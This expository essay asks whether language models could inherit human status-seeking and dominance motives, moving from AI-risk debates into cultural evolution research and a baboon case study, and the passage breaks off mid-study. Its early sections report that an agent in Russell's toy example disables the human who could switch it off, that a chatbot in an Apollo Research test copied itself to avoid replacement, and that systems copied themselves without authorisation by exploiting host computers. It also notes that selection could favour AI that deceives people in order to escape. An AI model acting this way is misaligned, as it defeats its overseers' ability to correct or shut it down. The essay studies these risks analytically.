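# Can status-seeking and dominance motives pass to AI models through human text?

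## The question and the argument that started it

Large language models produce text by predicting how a piece of human writing would continue. Much of that writing is about rank, such as who defers to whom, who deserved a promotion, or how a minister lost the king's favor. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on such writing could come to pursue rank itself. The question matters for AI safety because a system that sought status or control for its own sake would be harder to correct or switch off. The disagreement is part of an older dispute about whether any artificial intelligence would want to dominate people.

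The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Scientific American published their opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, on 26 September 2019. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and wrote that it does not supply the goal. The rest of their argument has three steps.

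1. The drive to dominate comes from natural selection. Among our primate ancestors intelligence helped individuals to gain social dominance and so to reproduce, which is why people now confuse the two.
2. Natural selection did not shape AI systems, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
3. AI systems will therefore lack the drive unless someone builds it in.

Step 3 follows only if natural selection is the sole source of the urge to dominate apart from deliberate design, and the animal evidence in the article does not establish this. Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. These cases do support the claim that intelligence is separate from the urge to dominate.

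Culture could be another source of status-seeking. Nobody is born wanting to be a cardinal, a professor or a billionaire. Children learn from parents, teachers, rivals and books which of these their society admires, and many then spend decades trying to become one. A defender of step 1 can answer that evolution supplied a general desire for rank and that culture only directs it toward particular goals. If that is right, a machine that absorbed human culture without the desire would know what people admire but not want it. If culture can also create or strengthen the desire, step 1 is false as stated, and it is no longer obvious that a system trained on human writing would lack that desire.

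LeCun came close to this point in the public discussion that followed the article, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces. "We fix our children's hardwired values by teaching them how to behave," he wrote, adding that laws and the desire for social acceptance have a similar effect. But he held that education and law act on people from outside, creating sub-goals, such as not stealing in order to avoid punishment, without changing the inborn objective. He thought machines would be easier to govern because engineers can modify their objective directly. This reasoning fits a language model less well than a system whose designer specifies its aims, because the objective specified for a language model is to predict text and doesn't include the aims of the character who answers the user.

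### Status, dominance and prestige

Status is a person's or agent's standing in a group, measured by the respect and deference others give. Dominance is rank gained by force, threat or control over what others need, as when a gang leader controls a town's only well. Prestige is rank that others freely give someone for valued skill, knowledge or generosity, as when colleagues bring a surgeon their hardest cases. Groups differ in their standard of rank, which is what they reward with status, such as wealth, learning or courage.

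Zador and LeCun wrote about dominance, the kind of status that robots seek in films about uprisings. A model that sought prestige instead might never threaten anyone, but it might claim credit for shared work, hide its mistakes, or push its own proposal on a group after a better one had appeared.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, whatever the cause. A motive is a lasting tendency to pursue something for its own sake, even when that hinders other aims. Neither definition requires consciousness. Experimenters can observe a disposition fairly directly, but they have to infer a motive, usually by making the behaviour hinder other aims and checking whether it continues.

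### Where a language model's character comes from

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. In symbols, it reduces −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. Repeating this across the whole body of text produces a base model.

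A model will predict a letter from a lieutenant to a general more accurately if its parameters somehow encode who outranks whom and how each would write, even though that procedure includes no explicit reference to rank. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the outcome as a predictor that can simulate many personas, based on the real people and fictional characters in its training data. A persona here is a character with traits and aims.

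Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers set up dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, then train the model to make knowledgeable, helpful answers from the Assistant more likely and ineffective or harmful ones less likely. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes the Assistant as pure roleplay before post-training and as still basically a simulated, human-like character afterwards.

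Status-seeking and dominance motives could therefore appear in the many characters a base model can produce, or in the one character that post-training selects. Post-training can weaken a tendency that came from human text. It can also create a new one if an agent earns reward during training by taking charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the inheritance view in January 2026, writing that models take "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pre-training, in a passage quoted in *On the Adolescence of Technology*.

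### Four levels of taking on a motive

A sentence such as "the model has picked up human status-seeking" could describe very different findings. It helps to separate four levels.

1. **Knowing about rank.** The model can tell who outranks whom at a royal court, or what earns respect in a mathematics department.
2. **Playing a ranked role on request.** Someone tells the model to be an ambitious courtier, or gives it the title of team leader, and it acts the part.
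3. **Seeking rank by default.** Nobody assigns a role, and the model still tries for leadership, credit or deference in many different settings.
4. **Seeking rank at a cost to the task.** The model goes on trying when this makes the assigned work worse. It keeps the coordinator's post, say, after a better-suited agent has offered to take over.

Evidence for one level is not evidence for the next. Any good predictor of human text should reach level 1, and a model that follows instructions well should reach level 2, so neither result would count against Zador and LeCun's argument. Level 3 is a disposition. Level 4 is closest to a motive, because the definition of a motive includes persisting despite a loss. It also weakens the most obvious innocent explanation, that the model seeks rank to complete its task, because rank that damages a task can't be a means to completing it. The model might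 still seek rank for some other goal, so tests that separate the explanations need to impose more than one kind of loss.

### Power as a means

A system could seek control without caring about rank. In instrumental power-seeking, a system seeks power because it helps with some other goal. This poses a problem for step 3 of the 2019 argument, because if almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain power, nobody has to build the drive in.

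Computer scientist Stuart Russell put the point to LeCun and Zador with a toy example in the 2019 exchange. He described a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions change the world with certain probabilities and earn rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human will interfere with probability *p*. The agent's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is the better choice however small *p* is. Russell stressed that the example contains no hatred and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully."

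LeCun replied, without disputing the arithmetic, that nobody sensible would build such a machine without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. In the toy example, a safeguard is a penalty *c* for pressing the button, and the agent then presses it only if *c* is smaller than *p*. LeCun added that engineers could update the objective whenever the machine behaved badly, and that a second machine could police the first. Zador objected that a robot that attacked people would invite retaliation, which made the murderous plan an unnatural and unlikely solution.

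This reply relies on designers to foresee the penalties, which is its weak point. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, and Russell took this as evidence that the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and had found out afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, said the disagreement was about whether people can handle the gap between the objectives they write and the values they hold. He thought it was unclear whether they can, but reasonable to hope so.

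LeCun also argued that instrumental sub-goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do, and that a robot that has delivered the coffee no longer has any reason to preserve itself. If he is right, an agent that wants power only as a means should give it up once it stops being useful, while an agent with a human-like motive for rank should try to keep it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the argument more generally in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He said that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create sub-goals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. In a 2025 lecture he had illustrated the idea with a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it faced replacement. Quanta traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI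 models. The testers had told the chatbot to pursue renewable energy at all costs and said that nothing else mattered, and a planted email explained how it might copy itself. The test shows a model finding self-preservation as a means to an assigned goal, as Russell would predict, but it is poor evidence for Hinton's conclusion that such systems "want to survive like we do."

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the general claim in Quanta, saying that people do not work this way. Someone you send for coffee does not first start to accumulate all the world's resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that the leading mathematical results on power-seeking face five challenges. Despite both objections, Russell's example still holds for the agent he defined, but it does not show how closely real systems resemble that agent.

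AI systems are more autonomous now than they were in 2019, when LeCun could say that essentially none of them were. Quanta Magazine describes agentic systems that carry out multistep plans by acting on their digital environments. If such an agent sought more access than its task allowed, an onlooker might call it a grab for control, but the agent could be trying to finish the task without any desire for rank. Instrumental reasoning explains this behaviour well, since access, resources and permissions are useful for many tasks. It explains much less well why a model would want a title or public credit that brings it nothing else.

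### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, disputes step 2. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems do undergo natural selection, which can happen without DNA. It requires three conditions, set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new systems from old ones, and companies copy what succeeds.

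Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is how much of the trait a system has, *w* is how many successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right measures selection and the second measures change between a system and its successors. Selection makes selfishness more common if more selfish systems leave more successors (a positive covariance) and less common if developers discard selfish systems (a negative covariance).

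Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes perform better, and firms under competitive pressure will copy it. He uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. He grants in an appendix that selfishness in this sense need not involve power-seeking, since an agent may spread further by giving some of its power to its offspring. Selection might therefore favour a charming or indispensable system over a domineering one.

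In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks with a version of the 2019 argument. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding does too, and many dogs are meek and obedient because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and that people still decide which AI systems to train, release and discard. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection and draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

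Hendrycks had anticipated the objection. He wrote that people under competitive pressure select for whatever keeps them competitive, which may not be safe. Boudry and Friederich concede part of this: some breeders want vicious dogs, an army may want lethal AI, and "domesticated" does not mean "safe". They also agree that systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, would be a grave danger.

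Three other researchers doubt that people can keep control of AI by breeding it as they bred dogs. In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they object to the dog analogy because farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Any imperfect control will also select most strongly for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

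In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. The example shows that a system can gain ability without gaining a wish to escape. It is a weaker answer to the worry about deception, because a chess program has no model of its programmers that it could use to deceive them. Boudry also notes that selection by thousands of users with different tastes is like selection by many breeders, and is still not blind.

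In July 2026 PNAS printed a short version of Boudry's criticism along with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress that breeders of complex AI can judge only outward behaviour and so may miss rare, catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They add that such copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", so selection in the wild explains little about the models people use today. It better describes what could happen if self-copying systems began to compete. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds that would let regulators see when a deployment is approaching that point.

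Selection can make a trait common, but some system must have the trait first, and human text is one place it could come from. Boudry writes that a desire for dominance must either be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection. Yet he attributes the deceptive or threatening output that current models sometimes produce to their training on text by people with "all our foibles and inner demons". The models, he says, continue a story as such people would. In *What Does AI Want?*, his follow-up to the PNAS exchange, Boudry insists that this yields only the appearance of deception, because a language model has no interests for deception to serve. That would put the behaviour at level 2, where the model plays a part that the situation suggests. Boudry grants that a convincing imitation of deceptive people can be worrying enough, and experiments can examine whether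 the behaviour ever goes beyond imitation.

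## What cultural evolution theory says can be transmitted

Zador and LeCun allowed that a drive to dominate could come from natural selection or deliberate design. Since the 1970s, biologists and anthropologists have studied a third way for behaviour to spread, called cultural evolution, in which people learn it from one another and nobody plans the result. Theories of cultural evolution concern people and other animals, not machines, but they bear directly on whether a desire for rank can pass from person to person without genes.

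### Two systems of inheritance

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out dual inheritance theory in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. People inherit genes from their parents, and they inherit skills, beliefs, attitudes and values by learning from others. Cultural evolutionists call each learned item a cultural variant. A variant spreads if people adopt it more often than its rivals. Culture can change much faster than genes because a person can pick up a variant from a friend or a stranger and drop it within a few years.

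Genetic and cultural inheritance affect each other. For example, people learn to herd cattle, and in populations that drank milk for many generations, those who could digest it as adults had an advantage, so the genes for doing so became common.

A cultural evolutionist can hold that a value is learned and that the capacity to learn it is inborn. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, attribute much of the variation among human groups to culture. They argue that genetically similar people in similar environments behave very differently because they have acquired different beliefs and values. Amish farmers, for example, live close to other Americans but keep to a very different way of life. Henrich and Boyd also think natural selection probably shaped the psychological mechanisms people use to learn from each other.

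### How learners choose what to copy

Chellappoo (2021) describes the field's view that systematic biases shape what people learn from each other. Three of these biases matter most here. Content bias means that an idea or behaviour spreads because of its content, as when a rumour about a poisoned well travels further than one about a mended fence. Conformity bias leads people to copy whatever is common, and prestige bias leads them to copy people whom others defer to.

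Conformity has a stricter meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. If 75% of a group behaves in some way, a learner who copies one member at random will do the same with probability 0.75. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* calls a learner "conformist" only if that probability is above 0.75.

Boyd and Richerson's simplest model, which Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2021), in *On randomly changing conformity bias in cultural transmission*, restate and extend, has two variants, A and B. A fraction *p* of the older generation has A, and each learner observes three of its members. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If two have A, the learner adopts A with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, and if only one has it, with probability 1/3 − *D*/3. The number *D* measures conformity. Three observed people all have A with probability *p*³, exactly two have it with probability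 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and exactly one with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². Multiplying each probability by the matching chance of adoption and adding the results gives the share of A in the next generation:

*p*′ = *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

Suppose that A is the habit of competing openly for village office, that 60% of adults have it, and that *D* = 0.5. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24 and 2*p* − 1 is 0.2, so the increase is 0.5 × 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.024 and *p*′ is 0.624. After ten generations, about 97% compete for office. In a village that starts at 40%, the share falls to 37.6% after one generation and about 3% after ten. Conformity amplifies whichever habit the majority already has, so two villages with the same genes and the same learning rule can end up with opposite habits.

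If *D* is constant and positive, everyone ends up with the same variant unless the population starts exactly evenly split. If *D* is negative, learners avoid the majority and the population moves towards an even split. Denton and colleagues let *D* vary at random from one generation to the next and found that a variant's frequency still settles at 0, one half or 1 if learners conform on average, though random variation can make the even split stable as well.

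Ambition comes in degrees, which a model with two variants cannot represent. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) defines conformity for such traits as a preference for clusters of common variants. Under many conditions, this fits data on human decisions better than models in which people move towards the average. If half the members of a profession work obsessively for promotion and the other half ignore it, averaging predicts that a newcomer will become moderately ambitious, whereas the cluster model predicts that the newcomer will resemble one half or the other.

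*Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, a 2024 modelling paper, predicts that the reinforcement of norms, rather than conformity, keeps groups different over long periods. If this holds for rank, the praise and blame people receive for ambition would matter more than the number of ambitious people they see.

### Why people defer to skill

Prestige bias depends on people granting rank freely, and *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) argues that they do so in exchange for the chance to learn. Some members of any group hunt, heal or argue better than others, and natural selection favoured learners who could judge who was best and copy that person. But copying from a distance is unreliable, and an expert has little reason to put up with an audience. Learners therefore evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with their chosen experts in return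 for time spent close to them.

According to *Power and cultural evolution* (Valković, 2026), the theory predicts that people of low status seek the company of prestigious people, speak little in their presence and praise them, joining in when others do. It predicts that prestigious people are confident but do not shout or make violent gestures, and that they answer praise with thanks and self-deprecation. They can lose prestige when their students surpass them, or when they start to treat attention as their due. Henrich and Gil-White's example of someone with very high prestige is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could not have forced anyone to defer to him.

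Dominance has an older origin and works through fear. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, trace it to a problem that biologists model as the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals want the same resource, worth *V*. A Hawk fights for all of it, while a Dove never fights. Two Doves share the resource, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight until one wins and the other is injured and loses *C*. If *C* is larger than *V*, and each animal can play only one role, selection leads to a population in which a fraction *V*/*C* are Hawks. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 8, a quarter of the animals are Hawks, and one meeting in sixteen is a fight between two Hawks.

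Animals that can switch roles do better if they use a visible difference to decide who gives way, such as size, the result of an earlier fight, or who arrived first. A stable rank order settles many disputes in advance. It also gives those at the top more resources, so selection favours traits that help an animal compete for rank.

Zeng and colleagues expect people to have inherited some of this psychology from ancestors shared with chimpanzees and bonobos. They cite studies in which infants of six to ten months used the size or strength of two characters to predict which would yield. These studies show that infants understand dominance, but not whether they want it.

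Culture also restrains dominance. Among present-day hunter-gatherers, people who bully others or merely give orders may face criticism, ridicule, ostracism and, in extreme cases, execution. Zeng and colleagues think that such norms made people who seek dominance more subtle but did not remove their motive. They add that the two kinds of rank can merge, because a respected leader attracts followers, who can then punish people who refuse to obey.

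Henrich and Gil-White attribute the disposition to defer to skilled people to genes, but prestige bias could still spread ambition through learning. Learners often cannot tell which of an admired person's habits led to success, so they may copy many of them. If people at the top are more ambitious than average, learners who imitate them may pick up their ambition along with their skills. Boyd and Richerson used similar reasoning to suggest why birth rates fall in industrial societies. In their account, people who put off having children are more likely to reach influential positions, where others imitate them, so the pursuit of position can spread through culture even though those who pursue it have fewer children. If this explanation is right, culture can strengthen the pursuit of rank even when natural selection works against it.

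### The standard of rank and the pull of rank

The disagreement about what culture transmits is clearer in symbols. Let *R* be the status a culture gives for an action under its standard of rank, and let *w* be the weight a person puts on status. Status then motivates the person to take the action with strength *w* × *R*. Someone with *w* = 0 may know exactly what the culture admires and not be motivated by it.

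Suppose a hunter can give away meat worth 3 to him and gain esteem *R* = 5. He shares if 5*w* is more than 3, so *w* must be above 0.6. If his neighbours stop admiring generosity and *R* falls to 2, he shares only if *w* is above 1.5. Many hunters would then keep their meat, even though they cared about status as much as before.

So an observer has to compare several kinds of behaviour to tell whether *w* or *R* has changed. A change in *w* alters the pull towards hunting, oratory, wealth and everything else the society rewards in the same proportion, while a change in *R* for hunting alone alters only the pull towards hunting.

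Almost everyone agrees that culture sets *R*. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) gives many examples. Hunting skill earns respect in small traditional societies, as creativity does in a design firm. In one university research group, technical ability mattered most for status and income made no difference. People in the United States sought status by emphasising their competence, while Latin Americans emphasised their generosity.

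It is harder to tell whether culture also sets *w*. Anderson and colleagues make the best-documented case that the desire for status is universal. In their review of research across the social sciences, they count a motive as fundamental only if satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health, it drives many kinds of behaviour, it is not a by-product of another motive, and it appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria.

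In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people whose status was one standard deviation higher scored, on average, 0.45 standard deviations higher on well-being. When business students moved from their classes into jobs, their well-being rose or fell with their status.

Status predicted well-being even after researchers controlled for how accepted people felt, which counts against the main rival explanation, that people seek status in order to belong. People also avoid asking for help when it might make them look incompetent, even though asking can make others like them more.

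The evidence for universality is weaker, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge. Their broadest source is a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which feeling respected was associated with higher well-being in every region. The survey measured feeling respected by asking whether people felt treated with respect and felt proud of something. A person could say yes to both without wanting to rank above others.

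Even if the desire for status is universal, it need not be innate. Anderson and colleagues give an evolutionary reason to expect a universal desire for status, but they also give a reason that doesn't depend on evolution. Status differences arise in every human group, and people with high status receive attention, privileges and influence. Children everywhere could learn to want status because it brings these benefits. They would want it at first as a means to other rewards, and it would become a motive in its own right only if they kept wanting it without those rewards.

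The review also contains evidence that *w* varies with culture and experience. In an experiment in five countries, people gave up money to receive applause, and the amount varied by country. In a negotiation, participants whom researchers had described as highly respected in their industry cared more about receiving respect than other participants did. These findings are consistent with a universal desire that culture and experience strengthen or weaken, but they do not show that culture could create the desire from nothing.

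Anderson and colleagues define status as respect and voluntary deference, which makes it close to prestige. They leave out studies of dominance because, they say, few scholars, if any, believe that people have a fundamental need to gain influence through fear. They also note that the desire for power differs from person to person and that some people actively avoid power. Their review therefore supports the idea that the wish for respect is widespread, but not that everyone wants to control others.

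People pursue status even though its markers vary widely. A monk may gain status by giving up the possessions that a banker displays, and contributors to an online encyclopaedia can compete for the respect of people they will never meet. Genes could hardly contain a list of such markers, but they could make it pleasant to believe that others think well of you. Ordinary learning would then attach that pleasure to whatever earns approval locally. On this view, *w* is largely inborn, even though nobody is born with an idea of status.

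The observation may also be partly due to loose use of the word "status". If an employee stays late, an observer can say that she wants promotion, and if she leaves early to see friends, that she wants standing among them. Because this explanation fits both choices, it can't predict which one she will make. Studies that ask a person's peers to rate their status avoid this problem, because they measure status separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

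### Norms that become ends in themselves

Research on norm internalisation describes a more direct way for culture to shape motives. According to *How we learn social norms*, people have internalised a norm when they follow it from a motive of their own and not because of surveillance or sanctions. They keep following it even when those around them break it. Someone who returns a lost wallet on an empty street, and would feel ashamed to keep it, has probably internalised a norm of honesty.

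The economist Herbert Gintis argued in 2003 that the capacity to internalise norms could evolve because many norms, such as those of hygiene and steady work, benefit the people who hold them. Once people had this capacity, a society could also instil norms that left the individual worse off, as long as the harm was not too great.

Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated the evolution of the capacity to internalise norms. Group members could take part in a collective action and punish free riders. Each individual tried to maximise a utility function, a formula that adds up what the individual cares about. Norms had no weight in this formula at the start, but under a wide range of conditions individuals evolved to give them weight, so that following a norm became "an end in itself". This happened much more easily when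 groups promoted the punishment of free riders. Promoting participation alone was not effective.

Most individuals in these simulations ended with an intermediate level of internalisation. Some runs also produced a few who would make extreme sacrifices for the group and a few who ignored norms completely. Such small minorities may have large effects. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) examines how a minority of norm internalisers can amplify selection between groups.

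A related family of models shows what culture changes and what it leaves alone. *Modelling social norms* describes one in which a person chooses an action *x*, such as the number of hours to give to a shared project. With only two of its five terms, the utility function is

*u*(*x*) = *A*₀π(*x*) − ½*A*₁(*x* − *y*)²

Here π is the material payoff, *y* is what the person believes to be right, and *A*₁ is the discomfort of departing from it. Suppose *y* is 10 hours, each hour reduces π by 2, and *A*₀ is 1. The best choice is then *x* = 10 − 2/*A*₁, which is 8 hours if *A*₁ is 1 and 2 hours if *A*₁ is 0.25. Two people with the same belief about what is right can therefore behave very differently if they give that belief different weights.

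After each round, *y* shifts towards the person's own past action, the average action of peers and whatever an authority recommends. The equations contain no such rule for *A*₁, so in this model people learn norms from each other but not how much to care about them. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* extends Gavrilets and Richerson's simulation, in which norms similarly spread through culture while the psychology that responds to them evolves genetically. The same division applies to *R* and *w* if culture supplies the standard and genes supply the weight. But the modellers assumed this division, so their results are not evidence for it.

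Internalisation also blurs the division. Suppose a society teaches its children that a worthy person strives to be first, and some of them internalise this. They would compete in whatever field they entered, even when they lost money, friends or sleep by it. They would have learned a motive for rank, though their inborn *w* might be no higher than anyone else's. A society that taught modesty could weaken the pursuit of rank in the same way.

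This extends models built to explain cooperation, and nobody has used them to show that a norm of ambition spreads. But cooperation can coexist with hierarchy. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* describes a model in which people first work together and then fight over shares of what they produced, and each fight changes their dominance rank. Simulated societies that began as equal became both cooperative and hierarchical.

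The learner must also be able to internalise norms. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gavrilets and Richerson's result assumes that individuals can already learn norms by reinforcement. *How we learn social norms* describes it as unclear how people store a new norm internally. A child may copy rank-seeking talk without internalising anything, and whether a language model could internalise what it copies depends on how far its training resembles human social learning.

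The psychologist Cecilia Heyes attributes more to culture than most of the field does. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, she argues that children learn from other people some of the mental mechanisms they use to learn. Reading is the easiest case to accept, because children develop specialised skills for it through instruction, and writing is too recent for people to have evolved a genetic specialisation for it. Heyes extends the argument to imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds. She thinks genes supply a simpler starting point, including a sociable temperament, attention to other people, and powerful general-purpose learning and memory.

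If Heyes is right, we can no longer assume that genes build our mental mechanisms and culture only supplies their content, which removes one reason for treating *w* as fixed at birth. But she is mainly explaining ways of thinking, and she already counts some social motivation as genetically inherited. Extending her view to ambition would require showing that people can acquire a motive much as they learn to read. The evidence would have to include cases in which the strength of rank-seeking changed while genes did not.

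### Power that is neither dominance nor prestige

Dominance and prestige may be too narrow to cover all of this. Valković argues that they are poor substitutes for the social sciences' idea of power, and she draws on a debate among American political scientists and sociologists to show what they leave out. Robert Dahl defined power as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that keeping issues off the agenda is also a form of power, as when a council chair makes sure land reform never comes to a vote. Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, so that they accept their place without complaint. Thomas Wartenberg located power in lasting relationships in which one agent limits another's options or changes how the other sees them.

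Valković also objects that cultural evolutionists do not ask who decides what a group values, or whether deciding it is a form of power. In the notation above, this is the question of who sets *R*. A priesthood that persuades a village to admire ritual knowledge above everything else raises its own rank without threatening anyone. Lukes's argument also applies to *w*, since rulers who teach their subjects to be content at the bottom reduce their desire to rise.

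Cultural evolutionists say somewhat more about power than this criticism suggests. Zeng and colleagues discuss coalitions and institutions, and describe how people with prestige can gain wealth and office, and through them the power to coerce others. But their account still treats power as the ability to harm others or withhold benefits from them, so it does not cover the power to set an agenda or shape people's desires.

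The broader concept is harder to measure. Lukes himself holds that people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about where power lies, because their judgement depends on what they think other people's real interests are. Valković recommends using several approaches together and does not offer a single replacement definition.

Her criticism affects how to look for rank-seeking in a group of people or AI agents. A member who writes the agenda, summarises the discussion for everyone else and chooses the criteria for judging proposals has considerable power, even if they have not threatened or impressed anybody. A study that counted only threats and bids for admiration would miss this power.

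## Cases in which rank behaviour changed without genetic change

If culture can change *w*, the weight people put on status, then *w* should have risen or fallen in some groups whose genes stayed the same. Nobody has measured *w* directly in such a group. Researchers have instead recorded how animals and people behave around rank, and that behaviour could change because *w* changed, because *R* (the status a culture gives for an action) changed, or without a change in either.

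### A baboon troop that grew milder

Sapolsky and Share (2004), in *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*, describe how the Forest Troop, a troop of olive baboons in Kenya, lost its most aggressive males to disease. Female olive baboons spend their lives in their native troop and take the rank just below their mother's. Males leave at adolescence, join another troop and compete for rank there. By 1982 many Forest Troop males were going each dawn to a tourist lodge's rubbish pit, where they competed with a neighbouring troop for food. These males were more aggressive than the ones that stayed behind, though no higher in rank on average. In 1983 infected meat in the pit started an outbreak of tuberculosis. By 1986 it had killed all the males that fed there, which made up 46% of the troop's adult males, and no other member of the troop.

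The surviving males were mild because the disease had killed the fiercer ones, so culture isn't needed to explain their behaviour. But by 1993 all of those survivors had been replaced by males that had joined from elsewhere since 1986, and the troop was still unusually mild.

Sapolsky and Share compared the ten males they watched from 1993 to 1996 with 19 males from the same troop before the outbreak and 31 from a troop about 50 km away. The ten males still competed for rank. In all three groups, males had dominance encounters at similar rates, neighbours in the hierarchy reversed their order about as often, and the top male kept his place for about a year. The overall rate of aggression was also similar.

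In the Forest Troop of the 1990s, a significantly smaller share of dominance encounters were between males more than two ranks apart than in the comparison groups, where the share was about 80%. Such encounters usually mean that a high-ranking male is harassing one who poses no threat to him. The troop's males also attacked females less and spent more time grooming with them. Low-ranking males had raised levels of stress hormones (glucocorticoids) before the outbreak, but their successors in the 1990s did not. A drug that induces anxiety made low-ranking males in the other troop scratch themselves and grind their jaws, but had no such effect on low-ranking males in the Forest Troop.

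Sapolsky and Share compared five males who joined the troop on known dates with 12 who joined the comparison groups, and their findings leave two explanations for how newcomers took on these habits. Either the newcomers copied the resident males, or friendly treatment from females who had suffered few attacks made the newcomers calmer. Females in this troop groomed newcomers much sooner than females in the other groups did. Genes could not explain the pattern, because the newcomers came from many surrounding troops. Nor had unusually gentle males chosen this troop, since on arrival they attacked females and drove them from feeding places as often as newcomers did elsewhere. The females did not seem to be training the newcomers either, because they were no less friendly just after a newcomer had been aggressive.

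The troop had about two females for every male, which might have reduced competition without any social learning. Sapolsky and Share compared it with troops with similar ratios in five published studies and found that those troops behaved like ordinary ones. A more serious weakness is that the whole case rests on one troop, ten males and five arrivals. In *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, a commentary published with the study, the primatologist Frans de Waal accepted that the behaviour may be cultural but thought the mechanism hard to establish without experiments.

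The males' motive for rank may not have changed, since they still competed with males of similar rank, but they had become less inclined to use rank against weaker baboons. Sapolsky and Share also mention experiments in which researchers moved female baboons of two species into each other's groups, and the females adopted the new social structure within hours. Such a quick change looks like the females adjusting to their companions, and it would probably reverse if they returned to their original groups.

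### Insults in the American South

In a culture of honor, a man who lets an insult pass loses standing. Anthropologists have often found such cultures among herders, whose wealth is in animals that a thief can steal overnight and who may live far from any court. A reputation for violent retaliation protects the herd. Many settlers of the American South came from herding regions on the fringes of Britain, and historians have long described southern men as quick to avenge insults.

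*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reported three experiments on white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. Each student walked down a long corridor. An actor bumped into some students with his shoulder and called each of them an "asshole", while a control group walked undisturbed.

The 83 students in the experiment then each completed a story in which a man named Larry tries to kiss another man's fiancée. Among insulted southerners, 75% had the fiancé injure Larry or threaten to, compared with 20% of southerners in the control group. The insult made no significant difference to northerners, of whom 41% wrote such an ending when insulted and 55% when not.

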